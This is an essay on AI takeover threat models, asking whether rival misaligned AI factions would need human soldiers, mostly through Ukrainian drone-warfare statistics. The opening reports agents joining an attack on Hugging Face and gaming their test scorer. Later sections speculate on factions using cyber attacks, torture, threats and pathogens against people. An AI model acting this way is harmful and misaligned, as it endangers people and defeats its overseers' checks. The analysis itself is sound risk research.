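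Cooperation among existing AI systems is poor evidence on whether rivals would settle. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were meant to work in isolation, joined a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents came from one developer and shared the goal of fooling the software that scored their tests, so they had no gains to divide. Models from different developers can behave very differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in simple games. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated in 69 to 71.5 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so in 1.5 to 6.3 per cent. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size or generation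 did.

Rival models also do not settle readily when they play opponents in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises, with options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The set-up probably encouraged this, because Payne gave the models hostile roles, had them move simultaneously, and did not hold them to any intentions they announced. Two factions with their own goals and a private channel for negotiation might settle much more readily.

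War therefore seems most likely while power is shifting quickly and neither faction can check that the other is keeping its promises. If the factions could verify a deal, or if their growth slowed and became predictable, they would have much less reason to fight, and so much less use for people's help.

### Winning without an army

Even a war between AI factions might not involve much fighting on the ground. In the discussion after his talk on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo said that "realistically, an AI takeover would mostly not be military", but didn't explain why. When the questioner clarified that the question was about technology for conquest in general, Kokotajlo said he thought modest improvements in weapons could give an army a large advantage. His example was a rifle that fires only when its computer calculates that the bullet will hit.

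Cyber attack is the most obvious alternative to armies for a faction made of software. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little about territory and fight mainly over crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. A faction that broke into its rival's computers might disable the rival and capture its chips undamaged, which it could not do by bombing them. It might also take over the rival's drones and disable them or use them against the rival, even if the rival had a much larger force.

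A faction could gain a great deal without defeating anyone if it persuaded the people its rival still needed. It might convince the staff of a power station to shut the station down, or a government to change sides. It might not have to offer much in return, and it could use threats. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* warns that AI systems that need human cooperation might use torture to make people submit, as Cortés used terror. Soldiers can refuse orders, but fear and deception would make their help easier to obtain than open negotiation would.

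Disease is a more limited weapon in a war between AI factions. An engineered pathogen could kill an enormous number of people, but it would not damage chips. It would hurt a rival only by killing the workers, soldiers and officials on whom that rival depended, and it could easily spread to the attacker's own workers. A faction whose machines had already replaced most human labour would have the least to lose from an epidemic, and could use disease to remove its rival's human allies without having to outbid anyone for them.

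None of these methods removes the need to control physical sites. A faction under cyber attack could disconnect a data centre from outside networks and keep running it. The data centre would lose contact with the faction's other sites, but the attacker would then have to reach the building, its power supply or someone inside.

The war with Iran has shown how much damage a physical attack can do to data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage in some places, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon divides its Emirati region into three separate zones so that it can survive the loss of one. The attack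 knocked out two of them, as Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported.

The struck sites were still offline in mid-September, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Large data centres are also hard to hide, Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP.

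The disruption nevertheless stayed local. AP contrasted it with earlier software failures at Amazon, which caused outages around the world. Amazon groups its data centres into 39 regions and moves work between sites when one fails. A faction spread that widely could survive losing a few buildings, so its rival would have to strike dozens of places and keep striking them during repairs. A cyber attack could disable many sites at once, and physical attacks could then stop the faction from restoring them.

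A campaign like that would need a large supply of weapons, but not necessarily a large human army. Iran damaged the data centres from a distance, without sending in soldiers. Capturing the computers in working order would have required forces on site to keep the power on and defend against further drone attacks.

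## Which fighting jobs drones have taken from people

Human soldiers could work for an AI faction as gunners, tank crews, sailors and pilots. Drones have not taken over most of this work, even though they now do most of the killing in Ukraine. Gunners still fire at the front every day, and air defences do more than drones to keep pilots away from it.

### Who does the killing

Drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in the Ukraine war in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025, according to a report by the French Institute of International Relations that Reuters cited. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), attributed 70 to 80 per cent of the killed and wounded in both armies in 2025 to drones. *Design, Destroy, Dominate* (Tourret, 2025) put their share of all losses that year, including equipment, at 60 to 70 per cent. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh,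 which Tourret calls the most drone-intensive war before Ukraine, drones caused about 45 per cent of the losses of armoured vehicles, artillery and air defence systems.

The detailed figures for 2026 come from Ukraine. Its Defence Ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded by drones from January to late October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). In September drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70 per cent.

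The share looks less stable month by month. The table compares the ministry's drone counts, from *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026), with the Ukrainian totals for all weapons in Centrum.cz's *54 400 vojáků, 8 000 cílů ve vzduchu. Kyjev zveřejnil bilanci října* (2026). October's drone count stops on the 25th, so the last row assumes the same daily rate continued to the end of the month.

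| 2026 | Russian casualties, all weapons | From drones | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July, monthly average | 34,100 | 30,200 | 89% |
| August | 42,020 | 29,554 | 70% |
| September | 46,230 | 32,739 | 71% |
| October | 54,400 | about 34,500 | about 63% |

Drones inflicted roughly 30,000 casualties a month for most of the year, while total casualties climbed steeply after July. The Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026) put the November total at a record 68,104. Other weapons may have become more important, or one of the two counts may have changed its method. Russia's greater use of armoured vehicles may partly explain the difference, since vehicle attacks run into mines and artillery as well as drones. The same article reports that Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps attributed higher Russian losses in its sector to the increased use of vehicles.

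More drone strikes have not meant more casualties either. Ukraine's monthly count of successful strikes nearly doubled from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). Over the same months, the drone casualty count fell from 29,572 to 27,072. The additional strikes presumably hit other targets on the ministry's list, which includes vehicles, ground robots and other drones.

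### Points for video

Ukraine's drone casualty figures come from a reward scheme. To get credit for a strike, a unit submits video through Delta, a military software system, and staff at Brave1, a government defence technology agency, check it. The unit earns points that it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that units receive more when they destroy more.

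Video makes these claims easier to check than most wartime figures, but it misses some casualties. In October 2025 President Zelensky counted 25,000 Russian casualties with video and another 2,000 to 3,000 without, according to UNIAN's *За жовтень втрати ворога тільки від дронів* (2025). A short clip also may not show how badly a soldier is hurt, and crews have a reason to report the more serious outcome. To avoid counting a soldier twice, checkers have to notice when videos from two crews show the same person.

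Drones also get credit for work that other weapons began. If a mine stops a vehicle and an FPV drone then kills the crew, the drone unit gets the points because only the drone filmed its approach. Ukraine has since extended the scheme to artillery and to reconnaissance units that find targets, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*. That change might correct some of the imbalance.

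The points also influence what crews attack. The Guardian reported that Russian casualties in September 2025 were double those of the previous October, partly because the government had raised the reward for an infantryman from 6 points to 12. A rise in the casualty count can therefore come from a change in rewards as well as from better drones.

The casualty totals used as the denominator are even less reliable, because the General Staff does not have video of every casualty. The two counts may also treat the wounded differently. The Kyiv Independent has described the General Staff's totals as soldiers "killed or irrecoverably wounded" in one article and as killed, wounded and missing in another. If the totals include lighter wounds that the drone count leaves out, drones' true share is higher than the table suggests.

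Journalists at Important Stories analysed a hacked database from Russia's statistics agency and found 194,885 Russian combat deaths up to September 2026. Explosions or shrapnel caused 177,009 of them, about 91 per cent, according to UA.News' *Russians launched an assault near Hulyaypole with armored vehicles but were trapped* (2026). Bullets therefore kill few soldiers in this war, but the figures don't show how many deaths drones caused, because the category also covers shells and mines.

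### Gunners

Artillery dominated the first years of the war. Drones have since taken over much of its work against people and light vehicles, but it is less clear that they have replaced it. Euromaidan Press reports Ukrainian figures of 106,000 Russian casualties in 2022 and 418,000 in 2025. Applying the French institute's shares to those totals gives at least 95,000 casualties from other weapons in 2022 and about 84,000 in 2025. The calculation is rough, since it combines two sources and the war covered only ten months of 2022, but it suggests that drones mostly added to the casualties other weapons were already causing.

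A plausible reason for this is that FPV drones are cheap enough to use on targets that would not previously have justified firing, as Watling (2025) points out in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the London defence institute RUSI that draws on visits to Ukrainian units. An artillery crew that shells one man on a path reveals its position for little gain, whereas a drone crew can attack him with a machine that costs a few hundred dollars.

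Artillery is still better than drones at several jobs. A shell arrives quickly, carries more explosive than most drones and cannot be jammed unless it depends on satellite navigation. In rain and wind that ground FPV drones, a howitzer can still hit a trench if its crew already knows the position. Watling reports that eight to ten shells are usually enough to destroy a soft target. Ukrainian units value laser-guided shells for hitting dug-in positions, because a drone big enough to carry the same charge would be expensive and easy to shoot down.

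Because of drones, artillery crews now dig each gun into a tree line behind mesh screens, keep it apart from other guns and rarely fire more than ten rounds at a time. They normally check for enemy drones before firing and wait if one is watching. These precautions work better than strike videos suggest. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that their drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russian crews recovered and repaired many of those hit.

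### Tank crews

Tanks have suffered far more. According to Watling, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025. In May 2023 it had detected 470 on the southern part of the front alone. An officer from Ukraine's Khartia Brigade said Russian armour north of Kharkiv had moved so far back that Ukraine was striking it inside Russia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian armor vanishes from front lines north of Kharkiv* (2026). In September 2026 Viktor Trehubov, a Ukrainian military spokesperson, said Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults.

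An armoured assault used to depend on surprise and on several kinds of vehicle arriving together. Reconnaissance drones now spot the column as it gathers, so the defenders have time to lay mines in its path. Strikes can destroy the mine-clearing vehicles before they reach the front, leaving the tanks behind them stuck. Drone crews and gunners in neighbouring sectors can also attack the column, so tanks massed against a thinly held position still face heavy fire.

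After saving up vehicles for much of 2025, Russia sent 35 tanks and personnel carriers towards the village of Shakhove in October and lost about 20. Four days later it sent 18 vehicles towards Myrnohrad and lost 13. These figures come from Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Pokrovsk offensive burns through tanks* (2025), which relies largely on Ukrainian military accounts. In March 2026 an attack near Lyman with at least 54 vehicles also failed, according to Verkkouutiset's *Kolme rykmenttiä lähti hyökkäykseen yli 50 ajoneuvolla* (2026). Mines and artillery helped to stop the columns at Shakhove and Lyman, so these battles do not show what drones could have done alone.

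Russia keeps attacking with armoured vehicles because they still offer speed and protection. One Ukrainian drone operator said it takes about eight drones on average to disable a "turtle tank", which carries a metal shell over its hull and turret. One or two can destroy a motorcycle or maim an infantry squad. A Ukrainian brigade might have only a few hundred FPV drones for a single attack, so enough armoured vehicles could exhaust its supply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's killer drones just hit a wall* (2025). But the metal shell restricts the turret so much that Ukrainian officers told Watling they considered the shell highly counterproductive.

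Rob Lee, the analyst who warned against writing off tanks, told Reuters that crews still use them in cities and in poor weather. But poor weather does not always help. In November 2026, three Russian armoured vehicles set out in fog and wet snow in the Kharkiv region, got stuck in a swamp and burned, according to UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, Russian armored vehicles got stuck in a swamp* (2026). In another small attack that month, near the village of Hirke, Russian forces tried to use frozen ground. Ukrainian paratroopers said they had defeated the attack, but the Russian military blogger Boris Rozhin claimed that the vehicles had delivered their infantry and gained more than 500 metres, according to iDNES.cz's *Půda promrzla, Rusové zaútočili v obrněncích. Ukrajinci je rozstříleli*.

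Some Ukrainian units have found a slower method. Watling describes operations that usually last five to ten days:

- The attackers shoot down enemy reconnaissance drones, then locate the guns, drone crews and supply routes behind the sector they want.
- Artillery and drones strike the supporting guns and drone crews, while bomber drones mine the roads so that replacements cannot get in easily.
- FPV drones attack the defenders' positions, then stay overhead in large numbers so that the survivors dare not move.
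- Jammers and artillery suppress the defence while tanks and armoured carriers bring the infantry forward, ideally in bad weather or when thermal cameras work poorly.

The jamming in the last step also disrupts the attackers' own FPV drones, so unguided artillery is especially useful then. The tanks fire on defenders who show themselves and draw drones away from the infantry. A suitably protected tank can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. One Ukrainian platoon had used the same four captured tanks for more than a year, although drones hit them two to 12 times on each operation.

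Ukrainian officers estimated that successful attacks of this kind led to losses of 5 to 10 per cent of the force, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed assaults without these methods. The estimate comes from just two commanders, and it compares successes with failures, which would make almost any method look good. More recent operations provide better evidence. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps spent several weeks hunting Russian drone crews near Lyman before sending in Leopard tanks, iDNES.cz reported. An offensive in late August 2026 that combined drones, armour and infantry retook more than 200 square kilometres and 14 settlements, according to UNN's *Ukraine's Armed Forces are bringing tanks back to the battlefield* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. A shortage of personnel is one obstacle to doing this more widely, according to the same report.

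An armoured brigade is therefore of little use on its own, but it might be very useful to a faction that already had the drones to clear its way. Such a faction could also try to build tanks without crews.

### Ship crews

Ukraine has used uncrewed boats to do work that once required a navy. It had few warships when the full-scale invasion began, and it achieved its most famous success at sea, the sinking of the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022, with anti-ship missiles fired from land. Naval drones became important later. In February 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence service released video of Magura drones sinking the missile corvette *Ivanovets* off Crimea. Naval drones and missile strikes pushed Russia to move much of its Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, further east.

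Drone boats also threaten the aircraft that hunt them. Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Magura armed with missiles shot down a Mi-8 helicopter on 31 December 2024, and that others shot down two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. Operators on shore could attack a jet without risking a ship or a pilot.

Ukraine claimed that Russia had lost 28 ships and boats and one submarine by late November 2025, according to UNN's *Enemy losses* (2025). The list does not separate losses to drones from losses to missiles, so the share due to drones is hard to determine. Russian crews still fight from a distance. Centrum.cz reported that in October 2026 Ukraine shot down 12 Kalibr cruise missiles, which Russia fires from ships and submarines.

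An explosive drone boat can keep warships away from a coast, but it cannot land troops or search a merchant ship. If an AI faction wanted only to stop chips and fuel from reaching its rival, naval drones might be enough. To keep its own sea routes open, the faction would have to defend ships against the same weapons.

### Pilots

Few crewed aircraft fly over the front in Ukraine, mainly because of air defences. The Institute for the Study of War says dense defences and jamming stopped both sides from using aircraft to attack supply lines just behind the battlefield, and it credits newer Russian drones with some success at this task. These drones are doing a job that pilots could not do, rather than doing a pilot's job more cheaply.

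Russian pilots mostly work from a distance, firing long-range missiles at Ukrainian infrastructure and releasing glide bombs along the front. A glide bomb is a heavy bomb with wings and a guidance kit, so the aircraft can drop it well short of the target and turn back. Glide bombs carry far more explosive than FPV drones, and Watling lists them among the weapons Russia uses against command posts, dug-in positions and drone pilots.

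Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, argues in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* (RUSI, 2025) that once aircraft get past air defences, nothing else in the NATO or Ukrainian arsenals matches ordinary guided bombs. These bombs cost about $20,000 to $30,000 each and can destroy factories, warehouses and command posts, and one jet can carry several. Bronk's example is Israel's 2025 air campaign against Iran. Iran had thousands of missiles and hundreds of thousands of drones. Small drones helped to open the way for Israel's attack, but jets and larger armed drones did most of the damage. Bronk told Forces News that expensive weapons increasingly need drones to help them reach their targets.

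Software has started to fly fighter aircraft in tests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in April 2024 that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over, and DARPA did not say which aircraft won. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to accompany crewed fighters. The first two designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. The Turkish manufacturer Baykar said its uncrewed fighter, the Kizilelma, shot down a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile in November 2025.

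These tests show that an aircraft can manoeuvre and fire without a pilot on board, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against a capable air force. The American design also keeps a human pilot in the formation. FPV drones have carried out hundreds of thousands of strikes in combat, so the case for replacing infantry weapons with drones is much better supported than the case for replacing fighter pilots.

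### Are armies without drones obsolete?

In May 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith claimed that every military not centred on drones is obsolete. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) republished the essay, *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, with comments. Smith argues mainly from cost. He quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, who says an FPV drone costs about $400 to $500, an artillery shell $4,000 and a German tank perhaps $5 million. On this argument, any expensive defence, such as an anti-drone laser, would face more drones than it could destroy. Azhnyuk sells drone technology, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion.

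Smith also cites Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. A team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day and carried out 30 other simulated strikes. One participant said that the NATO troops walked around without any disguise and left tents and vehicles in view. The exercise is good evidence that an unprepared army would lose heavily, but weaker evidence about how an army that had learned to hide and shoot back would fare.

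DeLong thinks Smith is broadly right about wars between a military that uses drones well and one that does not. He does not know what happens when both sides use them well, and wonders whether the result would resemble the trenches of the First World War with robots added. Two AI factions would presumably both use drones well, so DeLong's question is more relevant to them than Smith's claim.

Bronk replies to enthusiasts that in most cases only a small fraction of Ukrainian drones reach their targets, and fewer still do decisive damage. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI estimate that fits this for long-range drones: about 10 per cent get through even after air defences are saturated or broken. FPV drones do better than "a small fraction" suggests. A former drone operator, writing in War on the Rocks, recorded hits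 on 43 per cent of sorties, or 20 to 30 per cent if he counted missions his team had to refuse. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a typical range of 20 to 50 per cent.

The most recent figures are similar. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military, reported flying about 151,500 strike sorties and hitting 64,807 targets in October 2026, according to UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026). That is 43 hits for every 100 sorties, if each sortie could hit only one target. A hit often leaves the target repairable. In November they destroyed about a third of the targets they hit (21,666 of 62,769), according to UA.News' *New Record* (2026).

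Drones can be cost-effective even with a low success rate. At Azhnyuk's prices, the eight drones needed to disable a turtle tank would cost about $4,000, less than a thousandth of the price of a new Western tank. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* makes a similar case for long-range drones, which imposed severe costs on Russia between 2022 and early 2025 even though Russian air defences could shoot them down.

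Bronk's stronger objection is that when vehicles are about to break through, a commander needs to destroy them within minutes, and good anti-tank missiles or specialised shells do that more reliably than FPV drones. Ukrainian commanders still prize these weapons when they can get them. Bronk also argues that Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of soldiers, shells and equipment. Relying heavily on drones then let Russia concentrate on defending against one kind of weapon.

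He also pointed out in 2025 that Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite being among the world's best users of drones. That argument is weaker now, because Russian advances have almost stopped and Ukraine has retaken territory. But the August 2026 offensive used tanks and infantry as well as drones, so it supports his preference for a mixed force more than it supports Smith's position.

The Latvian report gives a different reason to doubt that drones win wars. Because drones can find and hit any large formation, both armies now send small groups to slip through the lines. This makes fighting at the front more fluid, but neither side can easily gather enough troops in one place for a strategic breakthrough. The French report that Reuters cited calls this an "air battle of mutual denial".

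### What casualty shares leave out

Even if drones cause 80 per cent of casualties, the rest of the army may contribute more than 20 per cent of its strength. Bronk argues that Russian troops are vulnerable to drones partly because minefields hold them up and because artillery and missiles force them to spread out. An army that gave up its mines and guns might therefore kill fewer people with its drones. The useful measure of a group of soldiers is how much worse the army would do without them, which casualty counts don't show.

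Drones can kill enemy soldiers without capturing the ground they held. A shortage of soldiers limited Ukraine's ability to clear and hold ground after drone strikes, according to *The Next Evolution in Ukraine's Drone Defense* (QOSHE, 2026). Until machines can hold ground too, an ally whose soldiers could move into the gaps left by drone strikes might be worth much more to an AI faction than its share of the kills suggests.

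Drones still depend on people. Ukraine's points scheme gives a rough idea of how much its army values killing drone pilots compared with destroying older weapons. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that destroying a tank earned 8 points and killing a drone pilot earned 25. The point values vary, and Janes has published a list in which a tank is worth 40 points and an ordinary casualty 12. Russia has also made drone crews a priority target. Its forces find the crews' hiding places and attack them with artillery, glide bombs and drones, and Bronk reports that Ukrainian operator casualties rose rapidly in the spring and summer of 2025.

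## How many people an uncrewed force needs

Drone crews are a priority target because uncrewed machines still need people to operate them. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which Ukraine's Khartia Brigade used ground robots with machine guns and several kinds of armed drone to overrun Russian positions, clear the mines nearby and set up a defensive perimeter. No Ukrainians were on the battlefield, but soldiers piloted all of the machines from a distance. Taking the crew out of a weapon moves people away from the enemy, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number an army needs.

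### The work behind a strike

An FPV strike usually begins with a reconnaissance drone. An observer watches its video, and an analyst works out whether a warm shape under the trees is a soldier or a decoy. Meanwhile a driver takes the strike crew and its drones towards the front. A technician checks the motors and camera, a bomb-maker fits the explosive charge, and a radio specialist looks for frequencies that the enemy isn't jamming. The pilot sees only what is in front of the camera, so a navigator follows the flight on a map and gives directions. Afterwards somebody has to submit the video to claim the hit.

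One person can do several of these jobs, and long-range strikes also need route planners, so no single crew size applies to a whole drone force. Much of the work is reconnaissance, which accounted for 274,850 of the 710,564 missions that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew from September to November 2026. h.ua's *СБС виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій за три місяці* (2026) attributes these figures to the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi. The figures count missions and targets rather than crews, so they do not show how many sorties one crew flies in a day.

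Recruiters look for a similar range of skills. Russia's Defence Ministry prefers applicants with experience in aviation, reconnaissance, electronics, computing, radio engineering or model aircraft, according to Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026). The Ukrainian branch's recruitment website invites people either to become drone operators or to serve in their civilian trade.

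### The size of the drone forces

The published figures for Russia's drone force come mostly from Ukrainian commanders. Brovdi put it at 86,000 people at the start of 2026 and 114,000 on 1 May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, estimated it at 101,000 in April, according to Terajima's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026). Syrskyi said Russia wanted 165,500 by the end of the year, and he had earlier reported a target of almost 210,000 for 2030.

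Brovdi's figures imply growth of about 7,000 people a month. At that rate the force would reach 170,000 by the end of December, so the target looks attainable. But some of the new members may already have been flying drones, because Russia created the branch only in November 2025 and it takes in people who work with drones across the armed forces.

Russia has also cut operator training from three months to two, according to Portal Obronny (2026), a Polish defence site. The same schools could train 50% more operators each year, but each would have less practice. The Kyiv Independent mentions a reported fall in quality at Rubicon, Russia's elite drone organisation, as it expanded.

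Ukraine's separate drone branch is much smaller. According to the Ukrainian outlet Fakty, Brovdi told the BBC in April 2026 that it made up 2 per cent of the armed forces and hit a third of all targets. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of RFE/RL, later gave figures of 2.5 and 35 per cent. The branch is still growing. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Second drone brigade in two months* that recruitment for another new brigade had begun by September.

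These shares cannot be compared directly with the Russian figures, because many Ukrainian drone crews serve in ordinary brigades. Syrskyi said in Censor.NET's *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones* that each line battalion has a drone company and each brigade has a drone battalion. Four territorial defence brigades now have two drone battalions and three infantry battalions each.

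In September Brovdi said that drones hit 85 per cent of battlefield targets, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. If his branch accounts for about a third of all hits, other drone units account for about half. If those units hit as many targets per person as his branch does, Ukraine's drone personnel together make up roughly 5 to 6 per cent of its armed forces. The share would be higher if the other units hit fewer targets per person.

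### Labour per unit of force

Labour per unit of force is the working time an army uses for each unit of military effect. For a drone force, it is the number of person-days per mission flown, target hit or casualty inflicted.

The table's headcounts for the branch assume a total of 900,000 people in the armed forces, which is a round number rather than an official one. The branch would then have 18,000 people at a 2 per cent share, or 22,500 at 2.5 per cent. The outputs are the branch's own claims for October 2026, as h.ua reported them.

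| October 2026 | Number | Person-days for each, at 2% | Person-days for each, at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions of all kinds | 255,605 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Targets hit | 64,807 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Russian casualties | 16,796 | 33 | 42 |

Each row divides the branch's total working time by one kind of output. A hit therefore took about nine to eleven days of one person's time, including time spent on reconnaissance and on strikes that missed. The real figures were probably somewhat higher, because the two shares date from the first half of the year and the branch has been recruiting since.

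If 2 per cent of the armed forces make a third of the hits, they make about 25 times as many hits per person as everyone else, whatever headcount is assumed. Radio Svoboda's figures give a ratio of 21. But "everyone else" includes medics, cooks, infantry whose main job is to hold a position, and the other drone crews. The ratio is also an average, so doubling the size of the branch would not necessarily double its hits.

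The most important omission is the infantry. The branch's autumn strikes landed an average of only 3.55 kilometres deep, and Brovdi said that 95 per cent of its effort went to the front, where Russian forces were trying to advance. Many of the people it hits are presumably on their way to attack Ukrainian positions. If nobody held those positions, the attackers could advance as far as the drone crews.

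The branch's count of its own dead also leaves out the infantry who died in front of its crews. It reported 82 of its members killed from September to November, against 50,289 Russians killed or wounded. According to UA.News, about 37 per cent of the Russian casualties the branch claimed in November were deaths. If that proportion held for all three months, the branch killed about 225 Russians for each member it lost.

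Counting the whole army raises the figure to about 145 person-days per hit, if the branch made a third of the hits in October. Ukraine's forces would then have made about 194,000 hits altogether, with 900,000 people working for 31 days. That figure overstates what drones require, since some soldiers do little to protect or supply the crews. The figure of nine to eleven days is too low, because it leaves out the soldiers outside the branch who do that work.

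Even the higher figure excludes civilians, such as factory workers and the staff who run communications networks. Where jamming blocks ordinary radio, Ukrainian drones and ground robots use Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In February 2026 Ukraine persuaded Musk to disable the terminals used by Russian forces. The Kyiv Independent reports that the loss affected Russia's battlefield command and its communication with its drone teams.

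### The human core of uncrewed war

In *Ghost in the Machine* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Ferguson, a US Army officer and historian, argues that uncrewed weapons will not free countries from the need for large armies. Ferguson claims that Western countries rely too heavily on the belief that machines can replace large numbers of soldiers, and that wars with more machines and fewer people will be easier to start, harder to finish, and no cheaper or easier to control. Ferguson also argues that killing people will remain the objective, because human suffering has the greatest effect on a country's political will.

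Ferguson supports the first claim with history. The United States expected nuclear weapons to reduce war to pushing buttons, then sent infantry to Korea. Iraq and Afghanistan each needed more than 100,000 American troops despite the technology available. Ferguson expects victory to keep requiring "large, highly disciplined armies in the mud" because once an enemy has comparable weapons or can stop them, both sides need large reserves of people to defend or attack positions.

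The war in 2026 fits part of this account. Both armies have many drones, neither can advance far, and both still use infantry to hold the line. But a small minority of Ukraine's forces makes most of the hits, which Ferguson's emphasis on numbers would not predict. Past cases of new weapons failing to replace soldiers are also limited evidence about machines that can do more of a soldier's work. Ferguson says the article is not a study of what uncrewed systems can do.

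The claim about cost depends on what one measures. Brovdi's branch reported that its average cost for each Russian soldier killed or wounded fell from $1,212 in September to $859 in November. But the war as a whole has not become cheap or easy to end, and by Ukraine's count Russian casualties reached a record in November. The full-scale invasion is also poor evidence that machines make wars easier to start, because by Ferguson's own figure it began with about 150,000 Russian troops.

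Ukraine's choice of targets supports Ferguson's third claim most clearly. Brovdi told the BBC that 30 per cent of drone strikes should hit military personnel, and that drone crews had orders to eliminate more soldiers each month than Russia could mobilise. Interfax-Ukraine's *USF units destroy over 100,000 Russian servicemen in year* (2026) reports that in June he announced plans to hit 650,000 targets over the next year, including 200,000 soldiers. His branch had hit 10,848 drone launch positions in its first year, about 30 a day. Ferguson quotes the drone analyst Zak Kallenborn, who predicts that an enemy with fewer soldiers to attack will concentrate on those who remain.

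An AI faction would need people for only some of the reasons Ferguson gives. The "human core" provides labour, such as holding trenches and repairing drones. It also provides purpose, since machines, Ferguson argues, have no interests beyond those their human masters give them. A misaligned faction would have its own goals, so killing its human allies would not weaken its political will as Ferguson describes. Its rival would gain from killing them only if they did something the faction needed.

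### Complements and substitutes

Machines complement people if having more machines increases how much military force an extra person adds, and substitute for people if it reduces that amount. If F is the force that L people and M machines produce, the two are complements where ∂²F/∂L∂M is positive and substitutes where it is negative.

An extra crew is useful only if an army has more drones than its other crews can launch. Suppose each crew can launch ten drones a day and the army receives 20 a day. Two crews can launch them all, so a third adds nothing. If the supply rises to 40 a day, the third crew adds ten launches a day. If better equipment then does part of the crews' work and lets each crew launch 20 drones a day, two crews can again launch the whole supply and the third adds nothing.

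Russia's expansion looks like the first case. Ukraine's Defence Ministry expects Russia to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than in 2025, according to Portal Obronny. That is an increase of roughly three quarters, while the number of people in the drone force would rise by 92 per cent over the year, based on Brovdi's starting figure and Syrskyi's target. If drones were replacing their crews, production should be able to grow faster than personnel, but these figures show the opposite. These are Ukrainian estimates of Russian plans, though, and transfers from other units could exaggerate the growth in personnel.

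Russia's terms for drone recruits are better evidence that drones have made some people more valuable. The ministry promises these recruits a one-year contract with a right to leave at the end, and says it will keep them out of assault units. Other soldiers must serve indefinitely. Long War Journal doubts that Russia will honour the contracts. It also warns that the drone force could leave assault units short of people if casualties stay high, though it doesn't calculate an exact trade-off. Russia planned to recruit 409,000 troops in 2026, so adding about 80,000 drone personnel would take the equivalent of a fifth of that intake.

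Skilled people are scarce in Ukraine too. Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, began seeking publicity because it needed people and money to expand. Its deputy commander told LB.ua that applicants say they want to fly and bomb, but many have never held a controller or watched a video about it. In other operations, equipment is scarcer than people. Brovdi said in August that his forces had only 14 per cent of the equipment they needed to strike Crimea, and could attack seven times as often if money from Ukraine's partners arrived on time, according to Главред's *Удари по Криму можуть зрости в 7 разів*. More drones would have let the existing crews in that campaign do more, while extra soldiers would probably have added little.

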